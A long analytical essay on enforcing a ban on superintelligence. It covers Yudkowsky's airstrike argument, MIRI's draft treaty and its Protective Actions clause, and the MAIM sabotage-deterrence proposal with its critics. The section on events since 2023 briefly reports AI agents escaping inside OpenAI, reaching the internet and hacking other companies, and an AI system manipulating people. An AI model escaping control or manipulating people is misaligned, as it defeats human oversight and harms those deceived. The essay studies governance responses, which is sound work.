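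Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would reply with nuclear weapons, because that "wouldn't end well for them" and its leaders probably know it. But he would not let fear of a nuclear reply decide the matter. If it did, he argues, one country could use its bombs to break an arrangement that protects all life on Earth.

The North Korean example is an easier case than the one Yudkowsky described in 2023, which he has not withdrawn. Russia has roughly a hundred times as many nuclear warheads as North Korea and could destroy the attacking countries, which North Korea could not. The example also assumes that China would join in the threat, although China has had a defence treaty with North Korea since 1961. A reader could find the example persuasive and still oppose striking a data centre in Russia, or in China if China were the country that refused.

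The essay also argues that to be acceptable, this kind of force should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", just as a person who pays taxes can count on not being shot for tax evasion. A government that does not want its data centre bombed can decide not to build one. That is a real difference from a surprise attack, but it is less comfort to the technicians inside the building, or to neighbours who had no say in their leaders' choice. Bostrom had such people in mind when he suggested that the attackers might owe compensation.

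Yudkowsky gives two more reasons for mentioning airstrikes. He wanted to make clear that this treaty, unlike some that governments sign, would have to be enforced. He also expected that if he left enforcement out, critics would say he had not realised the treaty might need it. Because some people have misquoted him as wanting to "nuke" data centres, he repeats that there is no reason to do so, since a conventional missile "will do quite well". That may be true of the data centres companies build now, but he does not discuss those a government might build in expectation of an attack.

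Yudkowsky answers the objection that a ban on superintelligence would require a worldwide tyranny by noting that states have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons for decades without one. This is a reasonable reply, but the comparison is limited because those efforts have sometimes failed. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site but chose to negotiate, and North Korea later built nuclear weapons. If Yudkowsky is right that a ban on superintelligence could not survive one such failure, the countries enforcing it would have to be much more willing to strike than they have been over nuclear weapons.

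### What has changed since 2023

Yudkowsky did not expect any government to adopt the policy when he wrote the *TIME* article. In the clarification, he explained that he had spent twenty years trying to make other options available and now expected everyone to die. He added that a coalition of nuclear countries could still choose to adopt the policy if many people one day decided that they did not want to die. The article is therefore better read as his view of what survival would require than as a plan he thought he could get adopted.

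MIRI has since worked parts of it into the detailed draft treaty, which includes the Protective Actions. In the online supplement to the book, MIRI thanks its Technical Governance Team for help with the draft. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

By 2026, Yudkowsky sounded less hopeless about politicians. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he writes that people proposing a national ban on new data centres asked for his opinion. He told them that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre in another country. They later added a provision against exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules, and he thinks his words may have contributed. Such export controls address the same problem as the airstrike, which is that data centres can move abroad, but with a far lower risk of war.

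AI systems have also started to cause the kind of incident that advocates had only predicted. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) review several in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, their post for the book's first anniversary in September. By March 2026 Anthropic had found that its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation state. In May, AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI and quickly reached the internet. By July they were hacking other companies. In a similar incident, an Anthropic system manipulated people.

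Incidents like these may persuade governments to accept a ban while the damage is still limited, which would leave fewer holdouts to threaten. But they also make a late strike look less useful, because destroying the building that houses a system may achieve little if the system can get out first. An attacker would have to act sooner, with less evidence of what the project would produce.

By autumn 2026, MIRI could point to calls for a possible slowdown from the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees. It was also circulating a memo of Chinese official statements that, in its reading, show China has been willing to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. This is encouraging for Yudkowsky, whose plan needs China as a partner, but a government willing to discuss AI governance could still refuse to help the United States threaten a neighbour with airstrikes.

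## The use of force in MIRI's draft treaty

Yudkowsky's *TIME* article left open when and how states could order a strike. Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta tried to settle this in the draft agreement they published in November 2025. Its fifteen articles ban superintelligence, restrict the hardware and research that could lead to it, and set out what members may do to anyone who continues anyway. Scher and his co-authors offer the text as an illustration, call its numbers guesses, and expect governments to renegotiate them.

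### What the draft prohibits

The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later. The two of them would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, check how their owners use them and propose changes to the limits. At the start, the limits would be:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
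- Anyone who wants to train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, meaning chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, must keep them in a declared and monitored facility.
- Members ban or supervise research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The same goes for work on better AI chips and on ways to train AI outside monitored sites.

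The technical body could make exceptions, such as for medical systems and self-driving cars, and people could keep using existing chatbots. The limits are still strict. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models, beginning with GPT-4, with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten times the proposed maximum. Scher and colleagues set the maximum low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

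The limit on chips makes the limits on training enforceable. In the 8-bit arithmetic that developers can use for training, which doubles the speed given earlier, 16 H100s running at half their peak perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The time they would need is:

$$\frac{10^{22}}{1.6 \times 10^{16}} \approx 7\ \text{days} \qquad\qquad \frac{10^{24}}{1.6 \times 10^{16}} \approx 2\ \text{years}$$

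A person with 16 undeclared chips could reach the monitored range of training compute in a week but would need two years to reach the banned range. The chips would cost about $500,000, more than nearly any hobbyist could afford. The 16-chip limit is twice the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

### A suspect warehouse

Suppose a member state other than the United States or China has a warehouse with 2,000 undeclared H100s. They draw about 1.4 megawatts, roughly as much as 1,200 American homes. Scher and his co-authors think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Satellites might miss this warehouse, so the other members may have to learn about it from someone who has been inside.

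If an electrician reports a site where she worked, Article X requires members to protect her from dismissal, prosecution and violence, treat any confidentiality agreement she signed as void, and offer asylum to her and her family. The technical body must pass her report unfiltered to the United States and China, which would also be gathering their own intelligence.

Another member can now raise the matter under Article XI, which covers disputes. The host state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unconvincing, the complaining member can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice that the host cannot lawfully refuse. If the Council approves the inspection by consensus, the host must open the warehouse within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another member may watch the site and search people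 and vehicles that leave. Both the host and the complaining member have to accept the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the host give up the chips, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions.

This is quick by diplomatic standards, since the equivalent deadline for explanations in the Chemical Weapons Convention is ten days. Scher and his colleagues hope it is fast enough for members to wait for a ruling before they use force, though they say the five days may need to be shorter. It is probably fast enough for this warehouse. Its 2,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days, so the owner might finish a banned model before the Council met, but that model would have used less computing than many existing ones. The chips would need about two months to reach 10²⁵.

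A site with a hundred thousand H100s, however, would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 hours, before the deadline for acknowledging a complaint. Members could lawfully own sites of that size if they declared them and accepted monitoring. The breakout time, between a state deciding to break the ban and building what the ban forbids, might therefore be short. Scher and colleagues considered having members destroy the existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a state that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided to keep the chips so that people could go on using current AI. As a result, members might have less time for inspections and sanctions before they had to consider a strike.

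### Article XII, clause by clause

Suppose the host refuses to admit the inspectors. Article XII, on Protective Actions, then becomes relevant. It has nine paragraphs.

The justification in the first paragraph is that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every member, so self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". It cites Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, on the right of self-defence. By the usual distinction, many of these actions would be preventive rather than pre-emptive, since the draft bans work that could be years away from superintelligence.

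Under the second paragraph, a member may act if it has "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is conducting activities aimed at building or deploying superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or "imminently intends" to. The draft does not define credible evidence or specify who judges it. Article II makes the test easier to meet by requiring members to presume that a developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence. This makes sense if, as MIRI believes, a developer could cross the dangerous threshold by accident. But it also means that a company that secretly trained a copy of DeepSeek-R1 for a translation service would count as trying to build superintelligence. The presumption does not cover undeclared chips that nobody has used for training, so a member would need other evidence of what they were for.

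The same paragraph requires any action to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The translation company would have to rely on these conditions, because the presumption does not protect it. Except in emergencies, members must first try other measures, such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The paragraph does not specify how long they must try or what counts as an emergency. This is a large gap, because the agreement is based on the premise that the danger may arrive with little warning.

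The third paragraph lists what a member may do:

- sabotage the project by cyberattack
- intercept or seize the chips
- destroy or disable AI hardware by military action
- physically disable particular facilities

In a post on countries outside the agreement, MIRI describes escalating from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware. Article XII does not require that order, but a member would struggle to argue that bombing the warehouse was necessary if a cyberattack could have stopped it.

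Attackers must also minimise harm to civilians and essential services, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Scher and his co-authors considered requiring members to put data centres away from cities but decided against it, partly because they expect that members could shut a site down without much collateral damage, which is more plausible for a cyberattack or a cut power line than for a missile.

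The fifth paragraph forbids members from using a Protective Action as a pretext for taking territory or resources, changing a government or pursuing wider military aims. The sixth requires the attacker, at the start or as soon as security permits, to publicly explain the purpose, identify the targets, state the conditions for stopping and promise to stop once the other side meets them. Under the seventh, the action must end when the coalition certifies that the work has ceased, when the chips have been destroyed or verifiably surrendered, or when the attacker decides that the threat is over.

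In the eighth paragraph, members promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression and not to retaliate or impose sanctions because of it. Under the ninth, the Council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can penalize the attacker as Article XI provides for other violations.

### Leaving the agreement

Under Article XV, a member may withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, a condition that the Chemical Weapons Convention also uses. The member must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable every cluster above the 16-chip limit, along with its equipment for making advanced chips. After withdrawing, it remains subject to Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

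Without this rule, a state could join, buy chips that the agreement denies to outsiders, learn what the inspectors look for, and then leave with a head start. Scher and colleagues also fear that one departure would set off others. They cite North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which UN sanctions did not reverse. They mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let the United States and China each permanently disable the other's chips.

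The draft treats a state that leaves the treaty the same as one that never joined, although only the departing state would have accepted the rule, which it did by joining. Even that would not be consent to an attack in any ordinary sense. The law on the use of force determines whether members could lawfully strike either state, and members cannot change that law by agreement among themselves.

### Why the draft mentions force at all

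Scher and colleagues acknowledge that arms control treaties usually leave threats of this kind unstated. They included theirs because they think the agreement depends on deterrence, and that deterrence works better when everyone knows what would provoke an attack. Yudkowsky makes the same argument with his example of Russia. Scher and colleagues also wanted to limit the use of force, and a treaty can forbid pretexts or require an attacker to explain itself and stop only if it mentions attacks.

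Another of their reasons is that states that came to fear superintelligence would attack such projects with or without a treaty. The *Summary* presents the draft as a way to avoid this, since it gives frightened governments inspections, a procedure for disputes and an orderly way out. This is plausible for a government that has already decided to attack, but a hesitant one might become more willing, because Article XII gives it a legal argument and a promise that other members will not punish it. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

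MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement with wartime alliances between rivals, such as Athens and Sparta against Persia, or the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. Such alliances exist to defeat an enemy rather than deter it. The post argues that deterrence will not be enough here, because some powerful people are so attracted by the prize that no threat would stop them. This fits poorly with the draft's commentary, which calls deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". The two views are compatible if threats would stop some governments but not others. But anyone who accepts the post's argument should still expect members to carry out some strikes.

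MIRI concedes that people could object to the comparison because the danger from AI may not look clear or external. This seems to be the comparison's main weakness. Unlike the Greeks, who could see the Persian army, members of this coalition would have to agree that a building full of computers was as dangerous as an invasion.

### Who decides, and who checks

Article XII says that "a State Party" may act, and does not require the Council's permission. Any member that found the evidence credible could attack the warehouse, even if every other member disagreed. Bostrom's unilateralist's curse therefore applies, and a mistaken strike becomes more likely with each new member able to carry one out.

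Scher and his colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. That is true of every limit on war, and governments still value them. A better defence of the clause is that requiring the Council's consent would let either the United States or China protect a dangerous project by refusing.

The Council reviews the attack afterwards, too late to save the people in the warehouse. Articles XI and XII also do not provide the compensation Bostrom had suggested. A review might still make governments more careful, since they would know they had to defend their evidence later.

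It would do less to restrain the two most powerful members. All the Council's active decisions need consensus, and the draft does not make a member stand aside when the Council is judging its conduct. If the United States bombed the warehouse by mistake, it could apparently block a finding against itself with its own vote, and China would have the same protection. This could be serious for Taiwan, which the draft suggests should declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If China attacked a chip factory there and called it a Protective Action, the clause against pretexts would forbid the attack, but China could block a Council finding that it had broken the clause.

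The veto also covers suspect sites. If the warehouse were in Nevada, the United States could block an inspection, and China would have to rely on its own intelligence and what its inspectors had seen at declared American sites. Article XII would then allow China to attack, which could start a war between nuclear powers. The formal procedure is therefore weakest in the two countries that lead the world in AI. The draft mainly offers them knowledge of each other's chips, which might prevent such suspicions.

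The first version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has no vetoes. It is on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and sets up a Council of 15, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones. A majority could order an inspection over the objections of the United States or China, and the Council would report on each Protective Action to a conference of all members. Article XII is otherwise almost the same in both versions. The November draft drops the strong central agency and leaves most of the checking to American and Chinese intelligence.

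There is a good argument for the change. Stalin rejected the Baruch Plan over this point, and the United States and China are unlikely to accept what he refused. The November draft is easier to sign than the first version, but it offers less protection against the countries most able to break it.

If the warehouse were in a country that had not joined, that country would have no duty to admit inspectors and would not have promised not to retaliate. The agreement would not prevent it from answering an airstrike with missiles, or with nuclear weapons if it had them. The promise could still be useful because it would bind any of the country's allies that had joined. If China had joined, for example, it would have promised not to retaliate for a measured strike on North Korea. That might keep the conflict from spreading, but it would contradict China's defence treaty with North Korea, and nobody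 can be sure which promise China would keep.

### The authoritarianism objection

To enforce its ban on research, the draft has members interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues agree that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse. If a company managed to build a superintelligence that obeyed it, they say, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, and little would stop them from keeping power permanently. They also suggest safeguards, such as giving several countries joint control and defining the powers narrowly.

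MIRI's reply compares the treaty with a world in which someone makes superintelligence obedient, which MIRI thinks very unlikely. Readers who share MIRI's view already have reason to think the danger of extinction outweighs the danger of abuse, so the reply is more useful for persuading people who think obedient superintelligence is possible. The surveillance would also be much narrower than Bostrom's "freedom tags" for everyone. The leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, by the draft's estimate, and the main AI conferences draw about 70,000 people. The ban on research is partly meant to keep the surveillance narrow, since better algorithms could otherwise make home computers dangerous enough to need monitoring.

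A smaller country might fear the coalition even if it trusted its own police, and the draft does less to address that worry. Under Article XIV, the Council can amend the agreement by its own consensus, while other members may only make recommendations. Its two governments could therefore change every other member's obligations without that member's consent, and countries outside the agreement lose access to AI chips.

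### The objection that no treaty can do this

Many people who hear the proposal think that governments would never agree to it, or would cheat if they did. Scher (2025) conceded much of this in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an unfinished version of the proposal. He said inspectors would struggle to find small data centres and to verify a ban on research. He could imagine both the United States and China moving some chips and top scientists into secret projects before the inspectors arrived. He also contrasted AI with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which governments agreed to phase out in 1987. The market for those chemicals was worth around $10 billion, while the chipmaker Nvidia alone had a stock market value of $4 trillion.

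Still, he called a ban on AI research "only a little crazy", because governments already forbid research on biological weapons and keep some nuclear research secret. He thinks one difference favours a treaty on AI, since a superintelligence that nobody can control, unlike a nuclear weapon, would give its owner no advantage, though this helps only with governments that believe it.

Another version of the objection is that countries outside the agreement would overtake those inside it. MIRI answers that outsiders would lack the hardware, because members would control nearly all the factories and machines that make advanced chips, and the outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. Members could also offer supervised computing power to countries that joined and ban imports of AI services from those that did not. This answer is reasonable if China is a member, but otherwise China's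 own chip industry would weaken the members' control over the supply of chips.

The *Summary* says that lack of political will is often an obstacle "right up until it suddenly isn't", and it describes a gradual path to the full agreement. The United States and China would begin by promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and by tracking their own chips. They would then set up secure lines between officials and tell each other about major training runs. They would sign the full agreement only after testing ways to verify limits. This would give the two governments years of practice in checking each other before either relied on Article XII, but it would also take time, which MIRI thinks is short.

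### The draft in 2026

MIRI does not appear to have revised the treaty's terms in 2026. The May *Summary* keeps the same limits and fifteen articles, but words the rule on force slightly more firmly. It says that members may use force only in emergencies or after "exhausting the alternatives", whereas the draft says that other approaches come first. MIRI's June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), still presents the text as a sample treaty. In July, Scher and colleagues published a version with the same limits in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI. This version mentions a new statement in which tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it.

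AI itself has changed more. The draft controls the training of new models much more tightly than the use of existing ones. Scher and colleagues thought this was acceptable in August 2025, when it wasn't obvious that the available models could do much to advance AI research themselves. In his talk that month, Scher warned that if AI systems came to do most of the research, inspectors would have to find out what people were using them for, which is much harder than counting chips. MIRI's June newsletter reports that an OpenAI model has solved a famous mathematical problem that human mathematicians could not. If models can do research at that level, a new draft would need strict limits on their use as well as their training, and members would have many more possible violations to investigate and less chance of being sure about any of them.

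## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Unlike MIRI's draft treaty, which depends on the United States and China signing it, MAIM would not need anyone's signature, because its threat comes from rivals' fear of one another. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models.

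Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were arguing partly against an idea that had support in Washington. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable people at most cognitive tasks (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). They thought a crash programme for superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation between states and, in the worst foreseeable case, kill everyone.

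### Why a state would sabotage its rival

Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence and China is not. If the Americans lose control of the system, it may kill people in China along with everyone else. If they keep control, they may be able to invent weapons faster than China can counter them, and perhaps disable its nuclear forces. Both outcomes would endanger China's survival, so its government can want the project stopped without deciding who is right about alignment. MAIM therefore has wider appeal than Yudkowsky's argument, which gives a government a reason to act only if it fears that nobody could control the system.

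In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

They also think a state could stop such a project. The data centres give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most AI laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. If every government knows this, each should expect its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, and so should not make one.

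They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human researchers involved. A country that was a few months ahead might use one to pull far ahead before anyone could catch up. Humans would also be supervising least during a recursion, so the developers would be more likely to lose control.

### Escalation and the measures to contain it

A state would start with espionage to find out what its rival was building. It could then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and finally physical strikes on data centres. Each step is harder to deny and more likely to start a war than the last. Escalating in this order is meant to give the rival time to understand the warning and negotiate.

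Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think governments could make these threats less dangerous if they took several measures:

- discuss in advance which kinds of AI work would provoke sabotage, and how severe it would be
- connect any sabotage to a specific danger to national security, so that it does not look like an excuse for economic warfare
- build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people
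- avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that only a military strike could stop them
- allow rivals to check what the data centres are doing, possibly with inspections by AI systems

It is strange to ask a government to leave its most valuable computers open to sabotage by its main rival, and to trust that rival to attack only in an emergency. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends non-proliferation to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, so the government would want those same computers secure against thieves. But if China can break into a laboratory, other people may be able to as well.

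### How MAIM differs from MAD and from a ban

| | MAD | MAIM | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the threat should prevent | A nuclear attack | One state's bid for AI dominance | Anyone building superintelligence |
| When the other side uses force | After the attack | Before the project succeeds | Before the project succeeds, normally after other measures fail |
| What the force does | Destroys the attacker's country | Disables the project | Disables the project |
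| Need for an agreement | None | None in the simplest version | Essential |
| What may continue | Keeping nuclear weapons | AI development that rivals can tolerate | Use of existing AI, and limited training |

MAD threatens to punish an attack, whereas MAIM mainly threatens to take away what the rival was trying to gain, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call this pre-emption, though much of it would be prevention.

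They use this difference to answer Wildeford and Delaney, who had argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that MAIM lacks features that make MAD work, such as reliable retaliation and a way to tell who attacked. They reply that MAIM needs neither, because the project is ruined no matter who sabotaged it. This is a good answer, but MAIM's supporters have not always described MAIM so carefully. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article arguing for MAIM, says the United States must make clear that a rival's destabilising project "will provoke retaliation".

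MAIM would permit far more AI development than a ban, since companies could keep improving their models as long as no country moved so far ahead that its rivals felt threatened. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a reliable way to detect and stop cheating. They expect deterrence to come first and lead to verified agreements. They want MAIM to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement.

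MIRI considers deterrence by sabotage insufficient. Its research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that a world of threatened sabotage may arise by default, but argues that even if governments can manage the tension, they will still need a plan, such as a global halt, to avoid unacceptably dangerous AI. If superintelligence kills everyone no matter who builds it, a world in which the United States and China approach it side by side is only somewhat safer than one in which they race.

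### Whether MAIM already exists

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that MAIM is the default and says it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. It recommends that governments keep MAIM in place and make it more stable. The paper's critics have sometimes confused the prediction with the recommendation.

The leading powers' data centres are plainly vulnerable to sabotage, but it's much less clear that this deters anybody. Most frontier companies are planning for a recursion, as Hendrycks and Khoja themselves point out. In September 2026 President Trump declared that whoever wins AI wins, which Rendall and colleagues quote as an example of the spreading belief that a race is under way. A president who expected China to disable the winning project would have little reason to talk like this. Defenders of MAIM would presumably reply that nobody has crossed the line yet, so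 the threat hasn't been tested. If so, MAIM is a forecast of what states will do later.

### Delaney's three claims

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has set out the prediction in a form that is easier to test. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes the case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage, though he thinks Russia might have more reason to attack, since it cannot compete in AI. He breaks the argument into three claims:

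1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China will sabotage American AI development, delaying it by at least six months.
3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

From these he concludes that the threat or use of sabotage will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. His normative conclusion is that the safest likely path is for both countries to advance slowly under this threat, and that people who want a good outcome should work toward that path.

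**China's fear.** Delaney puts the probability of this claim at about 70%. He expects Chinese intelligence to follow American progress closely, and thinks an intelligence explosion would probably take long enough for China to notice. But many influential people in China doubt that today's methods lead to superintelligence, and it is easier to find out what a rival has built than what it will be able to do. China would also still have nuclear weapons. It can keep their command systems off the internet, and if an attack missed even a few dozen warheads, China could still strike American cities. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

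The size of the American lead also matters. Wildeford and Delaney objected that the United States and China were only months apart in AI, which makes a decisive advantage look doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. If it could not, China would have less to fear, but there would also be less need for MAIM.

Delaney puts the chance that China would respond with sabotage at about 60%, assuming it fears American advances in AI. Governments will take large risks to preserve their sovereignty, and states already carry out cyberattacks against one another. But strikes on American soil would risk retaliation, and China might prefer to copy or steal American advances.

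Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They add that either might still accept the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI were visibly in an intelligence explosion. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also warns that governments might risk nuclear war to avoid losing their sovereignty, and looks at how the United States could make them less afraid. Delaney thinks this approach is limited because nobody could hold a dominant United States to its promises. He suggests that developers could, for example, train American AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments.

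There is some evidence that strategists take such attacks seriously, though it comes from the American side. In *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, Jacob Stokes raised the option of striking Chinese data centres. According to news coverage quoted by the blog Ludditus, he wrote that American agencies would have to consider the risk of a general war. A single report does not establish American policy, but Chinese analysts can read it too. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it "the height of recklessness" to attack data centres over how China might later use them.

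**America's reaction.** Delaney gives this about 60% too. Most Americans care little about dominating the world through AI and would care a great deal about avoiding nuclear war. China might also offer to limit its own projects, which would make it easier for an American president to present a slowdown as a deal. But the president might think China was bluffing, or might not want to look weak.

American policy could also move in the opposite direction. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, recommends that the United States commit in advance to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if another state attacks its AI infrastructure. Sanctions would hardly deter a government that expected to be destroyed if it didn't attack. But a public commitment makes it harder for the United States to back down. Delaney lists a stronger version, a promise of severe retaliation,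 among the policies for people who would rather the United States race than accept MAIM.

Multiplying the three figures gives the probability that all three claims are true:

$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 25\%$$

Delaney's 25% is the chance of a delay of at least six months, which is much less than a lasting balance. It also leaves out the case MAIM's supporters would like best, in which the United States holds back because it expects sabotage and China never has to carry it out. So 25% is probably too high as an estimate of the chance of a stable MAIM regime, and may be too low as an estimate of the chance of some effect on American behaviour. The inputs are one researcher's judgements, and if each were 80%, the result would be 51%.

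### Whether losing a project is enough of a threat

Three researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, raised what seems to me​ the most basic problem with MAIM as deterrence.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that a state threatened with sabotage might as well pursue its project, since it loses the project whether it gives it up or its rivals sabotage it. David Abecassis of MIRI similarly argued that sabotage would not hurt a determined rival enough to stop it racing.

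A small calculation shows how demanding this is. Say that superintelligence is worth *B* to a state, that the project costs *K*, and that sabotage succeeds with probability *p*. If the state loses nothing except the project, racing is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)B > K$$

With *B* at 100 and *K* at 10, rivals would need a more than 90% chance of sabotaging the project successfully to deter it. If sabotage also caused a further loss of 50, such as through a wider conflict, they would need a more than 60% chance. MAIM therefore deters better when it threatens more than the project, but that also makes it more dangerous.

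Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Its rivals could show growing alarm by escalating in steps, and could push the state towards safer methods by reserving the worst threats for the riskiest ones. The state would also have to spend money and time protecting its project. If it kept going anyway, it would reveal its intentions, and others could then consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would go that far. They may be right, but deterrence would then depend largely on fear of what would follow the sabotage, and they do not say what that would be.

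### Red lines and visibility

MAD's trigger, a nuclear attack, is unmistakable, whereas AI research becomes automated gradually. Delaney notes that the United States could enlarge its training runs a little at a time and never give China an obvious moment to act. Abecassis worried that a recursion might take only days or weeks, in which case a rival that waited for one to begin would act too late.

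Hendrycks and Khoja say that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if it turned out to be faster. They also say deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws often use vague words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave.

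The power grid is a better example than a vague law, which works because a court can decide what it means. No court could settle a dispute between the United States and China over whether a research programme was too automated. But an attack on the grid would be hostile by anyone's standard, whereas companies automate their research for commercial reasons. Rendall and colleagues say AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, so an intelligence explosion has arguably begun. A rival that wanted to act on the first signs of one could claim to have seen them already.

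MAIM also requires states to know enough about each other's progress to act. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argued that this progress would be harder to observe than MAIM assumes. The RAND researchers feared that poor intelligence would lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that both problems make conflict more likely, but say they would arise in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that any such race would involve fear and bad information, but less so about the attacks, because a government that has prepared for sabotage and announced that it is justified will probably find it easier to order.

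### Protected sites and early attacks

Governments that expect sabotage have a reason to spread their AI projects over many sites or move them into fortified ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, treat MAIM as an alternative to racing. But they warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they think would be dangerously unstable.

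Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project against every kind of sabotage would take so much time and effort that the state doing it would fall behind. This holds while the competition is close, but a country with a comfortable lead could take the time and still stay ahead. That is also the country its rivals would most want to stop.

They concede that some states might attack early. Russia, whose AI industry is weak, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They again reply that a race would create this danger anyway, and that MAIM gives a frightened government milder options to try first.

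The comparison with MAD partly supports the critics. Neither side gains by striking first under MAD, because missiles in submarines can survive a surprise attack, whereas MAIM requires states to keep their data centres vulnerable. But a country about to lose its data centres could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, so it has less reason to panic than a country about to lose its means of retaliation. It does have a reason to use its AI before someone destroys it.

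The same argument has arisen over a newer plan, *AI 2040*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It recommends a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Chinese data centres would be put in Canada and American ones in Mongolia to make them deliberately vulnerable, an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction". In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that vulnerable sites invite seizure or sabotage, and that a false alarm could lead to their rapid destruction. Unlike MAIM in its simplest form, though, the plan relies on a joint regulatory regime, which might catch some false alarms.

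### What the formal models add

Several recent papers use game theory to examine whether a shared danger would restrain competitors. The three described here don't include sabotage between competitors as an option, so they model the situation MAIM is meant to change rather than MAIM itself.

The most pessimistic is by Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two states are racing to deploy AGI. It is worth *V* to the winner and nothing to the loser, and deploying it costs *I*. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise both states suffer a catastrophe of size *D*. The payoffs are:

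$$\text{Leader: } \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I \qquad\qquad \text{Follower: } -(1-\pi)D$$

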